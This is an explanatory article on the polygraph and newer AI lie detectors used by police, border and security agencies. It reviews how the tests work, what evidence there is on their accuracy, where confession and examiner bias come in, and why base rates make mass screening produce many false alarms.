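# AI lie detection by police, border and security agencies: what the history of the polygraph shows

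## What do lie detectors measure, and how is their accuracy stated?

A lie detector is a device or procedure for judging whether someone is telling the truth, based on their bodily reactions, voice or behaviour. The polygraph is the oldest one still in wide official use. It records breathing, blood pressure or pulse, and skin conductance (how easily a weak current crosses the skin, which rises with sweat) while a person answers questions. Police use it on suspects, and intelligence services use it on applicants and staff. Newer systems analyse the voice, face or eyes. Some use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in recordings of people its makers believe were lying or telling the truth. Border agencies have tried such systems on travellers.

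The polygraph began in 1921, when John Larson, a police officer in Berkeley, California, built a machine that continuously recorded blood pressure and breathing during questioning. His colleague Leonarde Keeler later made it portable. The standard scientific review of the polygraph is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), written by a committee that advised the US government on using polygraphs to screen its employees.

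### A polygraph session

Most of a polygraph session is spent talking. According to the National Research Council, the examiner interviews the person for half an hour to two hours or more before the test. The examiner explains the procedure, asks about the person's health and goes through every question in advance, so that none comes as a surprise. The US National Security Agency tells people to expect the whole session to take two to four hours (*Your Polygraph Examination*, 2023).

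The examiner also tries to convince the person that the machine works. In a common demonstration, the person picks a playing card and then, while connected to the machine, denies having picked each card in turn. The examiner then says which denial was false. Some examiners use deception to make sure the demonstration works.

The examiner wraps a blood pressure cuff around the person's upper arm, attaches electrodes to two fingers or the palm, and places sensors around the chest and abdomen to track breathing. The person answers a short series of yes-or-no questions, usually several times, while the instrument records the reactions on a chart. In the usual numerical method, the examiner compares the reaction to each question about the matter under investigation with the reaction to some other question, and gives each bodily measure a score between −3 and +3. The examiner then adds up the scores.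 A total beyond one limit counts as deceptive, a total beyond the other counts as truthful, and anything in between is inconclusive.

If the chart shows a strong reaction to a question, the examiner then tells the person that there seems to be a problem with it and asks for an explanation. If the person misunderstood the question, the examiner rewords it and runs the test again. The person may also admit something. The final verdict may therefore depend as much on what the person said, or on the examiner's impression of them, as on the chart. The National Research Council thought it misleading to describe the whole examination as a physiological measurement.

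### Two ways of asking

People differ greatly in how strongly their bodies react, so the size of a single reaction means little. Every polygraph format therefore compares one person's reactions to different questions. The oldest format compares an accusation, such as "Did you rob the bank?", with a neutral question, such as "Is today Monday?" Most people find the accusation more disturbing, so truthful and deceptive people alike react more to it. *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm* (2025) gives this as the reason examiners moved to a different format.

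Most of them moved to the comparison question test. Suppose 4,000 euros vanish from the safe of a customs office, and a clerk who holds a key denies taking the money. The examiner asks the relevant question, "Did you take the money from the safe?", and also a comparison question, "Before this year, did you ever take anything that was not yours?" Nearly everyone has, but in the interview beforehand the examiner has hinted that an honest employee would answer no, so the clerk says no and feels uneasy about it. The reasoning is that an innocent clerk will worry more about this small lie than about the truthful denial, while a guilty clerk, who lies in both answers, will react more to the question about the safe because being caught in that lie is more dangerous. In a variant, the directed-lie test, the examiner tells the person to answer the comparison question falsely.

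The usual explanations of this format involve fear or arousal. One theory is that the threat of punishment produces the reaction. Another is that the thief's body has learned to respond to reminders of the crime, as Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to a bell. A third is that the reaction comes from a conflict between the habit of answering honestly and the need to deny. The National Research Council found no study that tested these theories against one another, and pointed out that under each of them a truthful person could react as a liar would.

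The concealed information test instead looks for signs that a suspect recognises a detail of the crime. Suppose the police have found the toolbox in which the thief carried away the money, and have told nobody. The examiner asks the clerk whether the thief used a rucksack, a shoebox, a toolbox, a pillowcase or a bucket, and the clerk answers "no" or "I don't know" to each. To an innocent clerk the five items are much alike, so the chance that the toolbox draws the strongest reaction is one in five. If the examiner asks five such questions, each about a different detail, the chance that an innocent person reacts most strongly to the right answer every time is (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125.

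The concealed information test relies on recognition. People involuntarily turn their attention to something new or personally significant, such as their own name spoken across a noisy room, and this *orienting response* shows up in skin conductance, heart rate and breathing. The test therefore assesses memory and does not directly target deception, as *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (2019) points out. In principle, it would work on someone who said nothing.

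Researchers broadly agree that the principles of the concealed information test are sound, according to *Effects of Mood on Psychophysiological Detection of Concealed Information* (2023). Suitable cases are hard to find, though, because investigators need several details that the culprit noticed and that no innocent suspect could have learned from the news, colleagues or the police. A man who says he found his wife's body, for example, has an innocent reason to know the details of the scene. The test is also unsuitable for most security vetting, where there is no known event to ask about.

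### Why no reaction belongs to lying alone

The National Research Council concluded that no bodily response is unique to deception. Fear, anger, surprise and mental effort can all produce the responses a polygraph records. So many things raise skin conductance that it is hard to infer the cause of a rise, and anyone can change their breathing at will. The measures also don't reliably move together, as they should if they all reflected one underlying state of arousal. For example, heart rate and skin conductance can move in opposite directions in the same person.

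*Your Polygraph Examination*, a National Security Agency leaflet, says, "Nervousness is expected and accounted for during the test." This is true of nervousness that stays the same throughout the test, because comparing the responses to different questions cancels it out. The comparison can't cancel a fear that attaches to only one question. The innocent clerk knows which of the two questions could put their job at risk, and if they expect to be disbelieved, they have good reason to dread the question about the safe. The committee's example was a weapons scientist who is asked "Have you committed espionage?" and then a question about petty theft. A loyal scientist might understandably react more to the first.

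Some truthful people are at greater risk than others of failing a polygraph test. Someone once punished over a false accusation may react strongly to a new one. The National Research Council also cited experiments in which members of stigmatised groups, including African Americans, showed larger rises in blood pressure during demanding tasks where negative stereotypes were likely to be relevant. It inferred that such people might fail polygraph tests more often when truthful, though it had very little direct evidence from polygraph testing. An examiner who already believes the suspect is guilty may also become colder or press harder on the relevant questions, and so help to produce the reaction that seems to confirm the belief.

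Not all defenders of the polygraph accept that it depends on fear. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a podcast debate from a British centre for security research, the forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin said that the instrument measures how salient a question is to a person and is not a lie detector. He argued that something a person has done is more salient to them than a mere accusation. His opponent, the psychologist Aldert Vrij, replied that Grubin was borrowing the theory of the concealed information test to defend a different test. Vrij's argument seems stronger. The National Research Council had already considered a similar defence of a US screening test and observed that examiners do not behave as if they believed it. If recognition drove the reactions, examiners would not go over the questions beforehand, because doing so dulls the effect, and they would choose bland comparison questions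 instead of provocative ones. An accusation that could end a career is also salient to an innocent person.

There is also a problem of logic, which better sensors do not remove. Experiments mostly show how often liars react. An official needs to know how likely it is that a person who reacted was lying, and that is a different quantity:

P(lying, given a reaction) = P(reaction, given lying) × P(lying) ÷ P(reaction)

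The last term counts everyone who reacts, including truthful people. Brain scanners and other proposed successors to the polygraph also assume that people with something to hide will respond differently from people with nothing to hide, and they have the same problem.

### Sensitivity, false positives and the index

To measure how often a test is wrong, researchers need *ground truth*, meaning independent knowledge of who lied. They have it in a laboratory, because they tell some volunteers to steal something and others not to. In real cases they often have only a confession, which the test itself may have prompted. They also have to agree on which lies the test is meant to detect. When the US Department of Energy screened its first 2,000 staff for espionage and sabotage, 85 people showed significant reactions, and all 85 then admitted to some minor breach of security. Some of those running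 the programme took this as proof of high accuracy. The National Research Council observed that if the target was spying, all 85 were false alarms, unless one of them was hiding something worse.

With ground truth in hand, the results fit in a small table. Imagine 100 people, of whom 40 are lying.

| | Lying | Truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 31 | 13 | 44 |
| Pass the test | 9 | 47 | 56 |
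| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of people tested who are lying, here 40 percent. *Sensitivity* is the share of liars who fail, 31 of 40, or about 78 percent. The *false positive rate* is the share of truthful people who fail, 13 of 60, or about 22 percent. Of the 44 people who fail, 31 are lying, so a failed test is right about 70 percent of the time. That figure would be much lower if liars were rare.

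The figures in the table depend on a *threshold*, the score at which an examiner calls a result deceptive. Changing it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter examiner could use the same charts to catch 36 of the 40 liars, but would then fail about 24 of the 60 truthful people instead of 13. Where to set the threshold is a policy choice about which mistake is worse, and the National Research Council found little awareness of this among the agencies it spoke to. In practice, examiners differ widely in how readily they judge someone deceptive. In a 1981 study, six experienced interpreters rated the same 30 charts on an eight-step scale of confidence. If the threshold had been set at the same step for all six, the most cautious would have failed 27 percent of the innocent people and the least cautious 76 percent.

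Because the threshold can move, researchers usually report accuracy with a figure that does not depend on it, the *accuracy index*, or A. A is the chance that a randomly chosen liar has a more deceptive score than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

An index of 0.86 means that if the test is used to compare a liar with a truthful person, it will identify the liar 86 percent of the time. It is not the percentage of people the test judges correctly. An examiner with a single suspect has a harder task, because there is no second person to compare. The table above shows a test with this index, on the common assumption that the scores of liars and of truthful people follow two bell curves of equal width. The test judges 78 of 100 people correctly when the threshold is set so that both groups have the same error rate, and 72 with the stricter threshold.

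Confusing the accuracy index, A, with the percentage of correct results is common, even among specialists. Both speakers in the CREST debate said the 2003 review found an accuracy of 80 to 90 percent for tests about a single incident. But the review reported accuracy as values of A. By the National Research Council's own conversion, an A of 0.8 corresponds to 72.5 percent correct at a balanced threshold, and an A of 0.9 to 81.8 percent.

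The percentage of correct results has other weaknesses. Examiners can raise it by calling hard cases inconclusive and leaving them out of the calculation. In one set of US government studies, the share of inconclusive results ranged from zero to half. When almost nobody tested is lying, a machine that passed everyone would score close to 100 percent while catching no liars.

### Three uses, and what makes a setting coercive

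Agencies use lie detectors for three purposes, and each needs separate evidence. The first is to investigate a known event, such as the missing 4,000 euros, by testing people already under suspicion. The questions can be exact, and liars may be fairly common among those tested. The second is to screen many people, most of them innocent, when there is no known event to ask about. The questions then have to be general ("Have you ever given classified information to an unauthorised person?"), and two honest people may understand them differently. The third is to test job applicants, where the agency also has to assume that a lie about, say, past drug use predicts quite different misconduct later.

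The third purpose is to obtain admissions, and the machine does not have to work for this. The National Research Council described a 1978 experiment in which researchers had told students in advance how to answer a test. When asked about it in the ordinary way, 1 in 20 students admitted it, compared with 13 in 20 of those connected to a dummy machine that they believed was a lie detector. Admissions are also important in real programmes. The FBI gave about 27,000 polygraph tests to job applicants between 1994 and 2001 and judged more than 5,800 of them deceptive. In almost 4,000 of those cases, the applicant had disclosed something damaging. A programme can therefore have *utility*, meaning that using the test brings benefits such as admissions or deterrence, even if the test has very little *validity*, meaning the ability to tell lies from truth.

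The setting for all three uses is usually coercive because the state body asking the questions also controls the person's liberty, entry to the country, job or security clearance, so refusing has negative consequences. Formal consent does not change this. The National Security Agency, in *Your Polygraph Examination*, describes its test as voluntary and lets the person stop at any time, but an applicant who stops still needs the agency's approval.

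Coercion matters because the comparison question test, on most accounts, depends on fear. Supporters have argued that liars with more to lose will react more and so be easier to catch, but a truthful person has just as much to lose by being disbelieved. It is unclear from theory whether higher stakes drive the two groups' scores apart or push them together, and laboratory mock crimes are poorly suited to finding out because volunteers lose almost nothing by failing. Fear also helps to bring out admissions, as Richard Nixon understood. He said he did not know how accurate polygraphs were, but "I know that they scare the hell out of people," a remark Grubin quoted in the CREST debate. The concealed information test is less affected by these problems because an innocent person does not know which of the five answers to fear.

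## How accurate is the polygraph when a known event is investigated?

The polygraph is most likely to be accurate when an examiner can ask about one definite event, and nearly all the research deals with tests of this kind. For its 2003 review, the National Research Council found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy and judged 57 of them good enough to use. To qualify, a study had only to describe its procedure well enough for others to repeat it, include both guilty and innocent people, establish independently who was guilty, and keep that information from whoever scored the charts. Relatively few of the 57 met the standard that the main US government science funders normally expect.

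### What the studies found

Most of the evidence comes from mock crimes in laboratories. The National Research Council reviewed 52 sets of laboratory results, covering 3,099 examinations of students, military trainees and other volunteers. It reviewed only seven sets from real cases, covering 582 tests. The table gives the accuracy index, A, for each group.

| Tests | Sets of results | Median A | Spread |
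|---|---|---|---|
| All laboratory tests | 52 | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.91 (middle half) |
| Comparison question tests | 37 | 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.90 (middle half) |
| Concealed information tests | 13 | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.96 (middle half) |
| Real cases | 7 | 0.89 | 0.711 to 0.999 (full range) |

At a balanced threshold, an A between 0.81 and 0.91 corresponds to about 73 to 83 percent correct. The slightly higher median for real cases means little, because there were only seven sets and their results varied widely.

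Laboratory results also varied widely. In studies where about 10 percent of truthful people failed, the share of liars who failed ranged from 43 to 100 percent. Where about 30 percent of truthful people failed, it ranged from 64 to 100 percent. The typical study had only 48 participants, so some of this variation is due to chance, but the committee thought it was too wide for chance alone to explain. The committee checked whether the size, quality, funding or date of the studies explained the variation and found that none did. If anything, newer studies reported slightly lower accuracy. A police chief who knows the average accuracy therefore can't tell whether the local examiners are near the top or bottom of the range.

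Accuracy may also differ between groups of people. The committee mentioned that in 1,141 examinations from training classes at the US Defense Department's polygraph school, truthful African Americans failed significantly more often than truthful white people. But nobody had published a report on those data, and a later set of 375 tests from the same school showed no reliable difference.

The concealed information test did slightly better than the comparison question test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Aldert Vrij, in the CREST debate, called it "the best polygraph test available". Supporters of the comparison question test reply that this reputation rests on laboratory studies. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) says that nobody has established the accuracy of the concealed information test in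 real cases, and that the existing field data suggest it misses many guilty people. Japan is the only country whose police use it widely. Even there, examiners give about 5,000 tests a year, enough to cover only 0.6 percent of the crimes investigated in 2018.

### Why accuracy is probably lower in practice

The National Research Council concluded that tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It also thought the published figures overstate accuracy in practice, but could not say by how much.

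Part of the problem is that mock crimes are easier to test than real ones. Medical tests rarely do as well in everyday use as in their first trials, because those trials use clear-cut cases and expert technicians. Mock-crime studies have the same advantages. The volunteer knows exactly what happened and whether they are lying, while a real suspect may only half remember the events in question. The test also takes place soon after the mock crime, and the equipment and examiners are usually better than those in the field. The stakes also differ. Only one of the laboratory studies that the National Research Council reviewed gave volunteers a stake that mattered to their lives outside the room, and that study was too small to be useful.

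Studies of real cases avoid the artificial setting, but examiners usually know something about the case before the test begins, and researchers often have to rely on confessions to find out who was guilty.

### Examiners who already know the case

*Exploring Controversies in the Art and Science of Polygraph Testing* (Ruscio, 2005) describes a 1986 test by the US television programme *60 Minutes*. The programme asked three polygraph firms, separately, to find out which of four employees had stolen a camera from a photography magazine, although nobody had stolen anything. It told each examiner that a particular employee might have done it, naming a different one each time. All three examiners failed the employee they had been warned about, cleared the others and expressed complete confidence. Three examiners are a tiny sample, but if each had picked an employee at random, the chance of all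 three picks matching the hints would have been 1 in 64.

Better evidence appeared in 2018 in *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment*, the journal of the American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body for examiners. Donald Krapohl and Donnie Dutton, both past presidents of the association, sent the same 15 sets of charts to 102 examiners, 73 of whom returned scores. Krapohl and Dutton told about half of the examiners that every chart came from a confirmed liar, and the rest that every chart came from a confirmed truth-teller.

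Five of the 15 charts had looked clearly truthful to both the original examiner and a reviewer. Examiners who expected truthful people agreed with that verdict 91 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for those who expected liars. For five charts that had looked clearly deceptive, examiners who expected liars agreed 91 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who expected truthful people. Experienced examiners were no more resistant to these expectations than new ones, although about half of all the examiners never completely reversed an original verdict. Nobody knew who had really lied, so the experiment shows how much expectations influenced the examiners, but not how often they were wrong.

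In an earlier experiment, 82 examiners read a polygraph chart from a person known to be truthful, and only 1 called it deceptive. When the researchers showed the chart again and falsely reported a matching fingerprint, 9 did.

A second scorer who knows nothing about the case can correct for this, and many agencies use one. But the second scorer still works from a chart that the first examiner's manner may have influenced. In the CREST debate, Don Grubin counted it as a success for the method that O. J. Simpson had badly failed two comparison question tests. Vrij answered that any examiner would have expected Simpson to be guilty, and that research shows examiners who expect guilt put more stress on the accusation. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it was thin in 2003, when the National Research Council found only one experiment that had planted an expectation before the test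 began. That experiment involved 28 examinations and found no effect.

### How confessions hide mistakes

A failed test often leads to the confession that researchers later use to check the result, while a guilty suspect who passes may go home without confessing.

The National Research Council illustrated the effect with a hypothetical group of 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the test and 100 pass. In this example, 30 percent of those who fail confess, but only 10 percent of those who pass do.

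| | Failed | Passed | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Guilty suspects who confessed | 60 | 10 | 86% |

A researcher who sees only the 70 confessions will report that the polygraph catches 86 percent of liars, when it actually catches 67 percent. Most of the test's mistakes involve people who never confessed, so the study leaves those mistakes out. Having someone else score the charts again doesn't help, because the new scorer sees only the cases that ended in confession.

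In 1991 the psychologist William Iacono described an extreme case of this in a thought experiment. Charles Honts and Steven Thurber quoted it, in order to attack it, in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). Iacono imagined 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and a polygraph no more accurate than a coin toss. The examiner tests the guilty suspect first in half of the cases, and stops if the first suspect fails. One in five of the guilty suspects who fail confesses, and nobody else does.

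In 400 cases the guilty suspect is tested first. 200 of them fail, and 40 of those confess. In the other 400 cases the innocent suspect is tested first, and 200 pass. The examiner then tests the guilty suspects in those 200 cases, 100 of them fail, and 20 confess. A researcher who collects the solved cases will find 60 guilty people who all failed and 20 innocent people who all passed, so the coin will seem to have been right 80 times out of 80.

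At least one real study made a similar mistake. Ruscio describes a 1989 report by Murray on 552 criminal suspects, of whom 239 failed and 313 passed. Of those who failed, 104 confessed. Other people's confessions cleared 3 of those who had failed and 18 of those who had passed. Murray counted the 3 as the only errors and reported an accuracy of 99.4 percent. He therefore treated the test as right about the other 427 people, though nobody had established whether they were guilty.

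### The dispute since 2003

Supporters of the polygraph have published two large reviews since the council's report. One, *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues for the American Polygraph Association in 2011, combined 38 studies covering 3,723 examinations. It reported accuracy of 0.85 to 0.89, according to *Does the polygraph work*, an article on a British practitioners' website.

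The association wanted the survey because it was about to require its members to use validated techniques. A technique used to produce evidence had to have an average accuracy of at least 90 percent and no more than 20 percent inconclusive results. If accuracy is the share of definite verdicts that are correct, a technique that only just met both limits would give the right answer for 72 people out of 100.

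The second review, by Honts and two colleagues, is much larger. It covers 138 sets of results and 11,053 decisions, and 59 of the sets appeared too late for the council to use. The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between the truth and the verdict, which an inconclusive result lowers less than a wrong one does. The average correlation was 0.69, which they converted to an A of 0.91. One of the three, Mark Handler, worked for Converus, a company that sells lie detection technology, and had edited the association's journal.

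An A of 0.91 is close to the council's medians of 0.86 and 0.89. The two sides broadly agree about what the studies recorded, but not about whether those results apply to tests in a police station.

Honts and colleagues argue that laboratory studies, if anything, understate the polygraph's accuracy. The correlation was 0.61 in studies that offered volunteers no incentive, 0.65 in studies that offered some reward or penalty, and 0.76 in studies where the consequences were real. Within the laboratory experiments alone, incentives made no significant difference. Nearly all the studies with real consequences were field studies based on police files, where confessions would inflate the results. The higher figure could therefore arise because liars with more to lose are easier to catch, because of the confessions, or both.

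Much therefore depends on how large the confession bias is. In 2019, Honts and Thurber called Iacono's assumptions unrealistic. If one suspect fails without confessing, they said, investigators will probably test the others too. Guilty people also confess for reasons unrelated to the polygraph, such as a plea bargain. These are fair objections to the thought experiment, but the council's milder example still holds, because it assumes only that failing the test makes a confession more likely.

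Honts and Thurber also cited a 1996 study in which Honts found the polygraph no more accurate in cases confirmed by confession than in cases confirmed in other ways, such as by physical evidence. They also pointed to 215 cases in which a polygraph had played some part and people were later cleared. In 44 of these an innocent person had passed a test before trial, and in 23 an innocent person had failed one, so a third of the innocent people with a recorded result had failed. They argued that chance would have produced as many failures as passes. These figures are hard to interpret, because the wrongful convictions that come to light are not a random sample.

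Their best evidence comes from two field studies that did not need confessions. When two people flatly contradict each other about an event, one of them is usually lying, so a perfect test would fail one and pass the other. The more often both pass or both fail, the less accurate the test must be. If each verdict is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the share of pairs with one pass and one failure is:

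*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

For a test that is right 80 percent of the time, that is 68 percent of pairs. Honts and colleagues give correlations of 0.72 and 0.80 for the two studies, compared with an average of 0.71 for all field studies. These results are evidence against the idea that confessions account for all of the polygraph's apparent success. But there are only two studies, and an examiner who knows that one of the pair has already failed has a reason to pass the other, which would make the test look more accurate than it is.

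Honts and Thurber also wrote that, to their knowledge, no study had found the comparison question test to perform at chance. That is wrong, because *Meta-analysis of Mock Crime Studies of the Control Question Polygraph Technique* (Kircher, Horowitz and Raskin, 1988) reviewed 14 experiments and reported accuracies from chance to 100 percent. Two of those three researchers had often written with Honts.

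In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018), the critics Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the research since 2003. They concluded that its quality had changed little and that the test's error rate was still unknown. They also accused supporters of misrepresenting the council's report as backing for claims of 90 percent accuracy. In the CREST debate, Vrij complained that nobody can explain why the comparison question test works. He compared it to an airport scanner whose operators don't know which dangerous materials it can detect. The unexplained scatter in the laboratory results lends some support to his complaint.

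The critics have the stronger argument about field accuracy. The laboratory results are good evidence that the polygraph does better than chance, because researchers in the laboratory know who lied. The field studies are much weaker evidence that it does as well in real investigations. Even Honts and colleagues called the methods of the 50 field studies they examined "surprisingly and disturbingly invariant", because nearly all the studies relied on confessions.

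An agency's rules can also lead to many innocent people being interrogated, even when the test is reasonably accurate. Honts and colleagues cite Honts's 2017 analysis of FBI policy, which was based on court testimony and government data. The FBI prioritized catching liars and treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts estimated that only 17 percent of innocent people tested under this policy would avoid interrogation.

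Both sides accept that people can deliberately distort their results. The National Research Council concluded that people can consciously alter every reaction a polygraph records. The council's accuracy figures apply only to people untrained in doing so, and it could not tell how reliably examiners notice such attempts. Honts and colleagues agree that experiments have shown this weakness, but describe the evidence from real cases as anecdotal. Accuracy may be lowest for the suspects who matter most, because people with a lot to hide have the most reason to prepare.

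### Scoring the charts by computer

The National Research Council expected only modest gains from using software to score polygraph recordings. In theory, software can use more of the recording than a human scorer and weight each measurement more suitably. But no one had shown that the existing programs were more accurate than people, and better scoring can't remove the ambiguity of the reactions.

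The later evidence fits that forecast. Krapohl and Dutton wrote in the American Polygraph Association journal that every study comparing software with human scorers had found the software slightly but consistently better, and they cited five such studies from 1988 to 2014. They then ran a widely available program on 15 of their own charts. It agreed with the original examiner on all ten clear charts and gave a definite verdict on four of the five that the examiner had found inconclusive. Nobody knew who had lied, so we can't tell whether those four verdicts were right.

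Scoring software may be more useful in police work than these comparisons suggest, because rumours about a suspect don't affect it. Krapohl and Dutton recommended it as a check on biased scoring but did not think it could replace the examiner, who can notice a noise or an interruption that caused a reaction.

Early machine learning added little to polygraph scoring. In the 2019 volume of the American Polygraph Association journal, Raymond Nelson described using a genetic algorithm, which tries many formulas and keeps varying the best ones, to find the most useful weights for the signals recorded in 36 field examinations. The algorithm gave skin conductance 54 percent of the weight, blood pressure and pulse 34 percent, and breathing 12 percent. Nelson noted that these weights were similar to those already in use.

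By 2025 researchers were developing scoring algorithms based on deep learning, which can find patterns in polygraph recordings that nobody specified in advance. Training the software still requires recordings where someone knows who lied. Mock crimes can provide these, but the volunteers have little to lose. Solved crimes provide recordings of real suspects, but if confessions solved the crimes, the training cases will leave out many of the polygraph's mistakes. Testing the software on more cases of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

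## Why does the same test perform so badly in mass screening?

*Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), a National Academies news release about the council's review, gives two reasons why the polygraph is not accurate enough for screening staff. The test is almost certainly less accurate in screening than in the investigation of a known event. Also, so few of the people screened are guilty that a test sensitive enough to catch most of them will also fail large numbers of innocent people. The rarity of guilt is the bigger problem, and it would affect any other lie detector in the same way.

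### Counting the false alarms

Suppose an agency tests *n* people, of whom a share *b* are lying (the base rate). The test has a sensitivity of *s* and a false positive rate of *f*. On average, *n* × *b* × *s* liars and *n* × (1 − *b*) × *f* truthful people will fail. Dividing the number of truthful people by the number of liars gives what the National Research Council called the *false positive index*, the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty person caught:

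false positive index = *f* × (1 − *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b*)

The index does not depend on how many people are tested. The chance that someone who fails is lying is 1 ÷ (1 + index).

The ratio *f* ÷ *s* depends on the test and its threshold, while (1 − *b*) ÷ *b* depends only on who takes the test. The second ratio equals 1 in a group of suspects where half are lying, and 999 in a workforce where 1 in 1,000 is a spy. The same test therefore produces 999 times as many false alarms per liar in the workforce.

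A test with an accuracy index, A, of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the liars will also fail about 12 percent of truthful people. If half of the people tested are lying, the false positive index (the number of truthful people who fail for each liar who fails) is 0.23, and 81 percent of those who fail are lying. If 1 in 1,000 is lying, the index is 232, and only about 0.4 percent of those who fail are lying.

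Nobody knows the true base rate of spying. The National Research Council suggested estimating it by taking the 139 Americans known to have faced spying charges between 1940 and 1994, adding an estimate of the spies who never came to public attention, and dividing by the number of people with access to important secrets. A rate of 1 in 1,000 may well be too high. When the council wrote, the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if there had been ten, the base rate would be 1 in 10,000, and the false positive index would be about ten times higher than at 1 in 1,000.

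### Strict and lenient thresholds

An agency can reduce false alarms by requiring a more deceptive score before it fails anyone, but more spies will then pass. To show how many more, the National Research Council used the model of two equally wide bell curves, one for truthful people's scores and one for liars'. A fixes the distance *d* between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve:

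A = Φ(*d* ÷ √2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The √2 appears because A compares two people whose scores both vary.

When A is 0.90, *d* is 1.81. To catch 80 percent of liars, the threshold has to be 0.84 standard deviations below the liars' peak, which is 0.97 above the truthful people's peak. About one truthful person in six then fails the test. Raising the threshold to 2.65 above the truthful people's peak cuts the false positive rate to about 1 in 250, but the test then catches only 20 percent of liars.

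The National Research Council applied the model to 10,000 imaginary criminal suspects, of whom 5,000 were guilty, and 10,000 imaginary employees of national laboratories, of whom 10 were spies. It assumed an A of 0.90, which it considered better than the polygraph achieves in practice.

| Threshold | Guilty suspects who fail (of 5,000) | Innocent suspects who fail (of 5,000) | Spies who fail (of 10) | Loyal staff who fail (of 9,990) |
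|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4,000 | 800 | 8 | 1,598 |
| Middle | 2,500 | 170 | 5 | 340 |
| Lenient | 1,000 | 19 | 2 | 39 |

With the strict threshold, 83 percent of the suspects who fail are guilty. Among the employees, the same threshold catches 8 of the 10 spies, but about 1,600 loyal staff also fail, and no one can tell from the test results alone who the spies are. With the lenient threshold, only about 40 loyal staff fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

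The council chose the bell curves for convenience and warned readers not to take the exact figures literally, but it thought other plausible curves would give results of the same order of magnitude.

Several US agencies appeared to use lenient thresholds. The Defense Department reported that 290 of its 8,784 counterintelligence tests, or 3 percent, had produced a significant reaction or important information. The National Research Council calculated that if nearly all of those were false alarms, the tests would catch 48 percent of spies if their A was 0.90, and 25 percent if it was 0.80. The FBI tested about 700 staff after the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an agent who had spied for Moscow, and its director said that fewer than 1 percent had unresolved results. A test that fails 1 percent of people would catch 30 percent of spies if its A was 0.90, and 13 percent if it was 0.80.

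The council considered what would have happened if Hanssen had taken such a test three times in his 15 years of spying. If the three results were independent, he would have had about a one in three chance of passing every time with an A of 0.90, and about a two in three chance with an A of 0.80.

Passing a lenient test is therefore very weak evidence of loyalty. In the council's example, 1 in 1,000 employees is a spy, compared with 8 in 9,959, or about 1 in 1,245, of those who pass. Yet the council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that passing clears a person of suspicion. An agency that relaxes its other precautions because of this belief could end up less secure than it would be without the test.

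### Why the test is also less accurate in screening

These calculations assume that the polygraph is as accurate in screening as in a criminal investigation, and it probably isn't. In screening, the examiner has no specific accusation to compare with the vague comparison question about past misdeeds. A screening question such as "Have you had any unauthorised foreign contacts?" is also a vague question about the past, so the National Research Council expected reactions to the two kinds of question to be harder to tell apart.

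People may also be unsure whether they have anything to admit. An employee asked about mishandling secrets may react strongly because they remember briefly carrying a classified report out of a secure area without wrapping it properly. A colleague who did the same may not think of it at all. The examiner can explain what the question covers, but this won't remove the doubt unless the employee mentions what is troubling them.

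After a theft, the police may find evidence of who lied, but when an employee denies ever having passed on a secret, there is usually no way to check. Agencies also turn away many applicants who fail, so they never learn how those people would have behaved. They could compare the polygraph scores of the applicants they hire with those people's later security records, but the National Research Council knew of no study that had done so. Without such checks, examiners have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

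The few studies of screening are not reassuring. In a 1989 experiment, examiners missed 66 percent of the guilty volunteers. A later study from the Defense Department's polygraph school produced an A of 0.90, but its design favoured the test. When truthful volunteers failed, examiners looked for an innocent explanation, and the researchers removed some of these people from the study, but nobody looked for similar reasons to remove liars who had failed.

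The National Research Council found only one study of real screening. It covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport and gave an A of 0.81, in the bottom quarter of the results the council collected. The examiners had scored the charts by impression, and the study did not meet the council's minimum standards. In the American Polygraph Association's 2011 survey, accuracy was 0.85 for tests covering several issues and 0.89 for tests about one event, although the margins of error overlapped.

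In several experiments, examiners could tell that a volunteer was lying but not which answer was the lie. If the chart points to the wrong question, a real spy could admit some minor lapse in that area, and the examiner might accept it as the explanation.

### How accurate would a test have to be?

A more accurate test would produce fewer false alarms, but it would have to be almost perfect to screen for spies well. The table shows the false positive index for a test that catches 80 percent of spies when 1 in 1,000 employees is a spy. The National Research Council published the figures for A up to 0.90, and the others follow from the same model.

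| A | Loyal staff flagged for each spy caught |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 741 |
| 0.70 | 634 |
| 0.80 | 452 |
| 0.90 | 208 |
| 0.95 | 86 |
| 0.99 | 9 |
| 0.998 | 0.8 |

Improving A from 0.80 to 0.90 would be a major advance in lie detection, but it would still leave more than 200 false alarms for each spy. To reduce that to one false alarm for each spy, A would have to be about 0.998.

The formula for the index gives the same requirement without assuming bell curves. A test that catches 80 percent of spies produces one false alarm per spy caught only if about 1 in 1,250 loyal employees fails. With an A of 0.90, about 1 in 6 loyal employees fails. Proving that a test met the requirement would also be hard, because researchers would have to test about 3,700 truthful people without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was low enough.

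This limit applies to machine learning as much as to the polygraph, because the formula does not depend on how a detector works. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), a critique of an automated lie detector for European borders, cites the council's warning about screening populations where few people are guilty.

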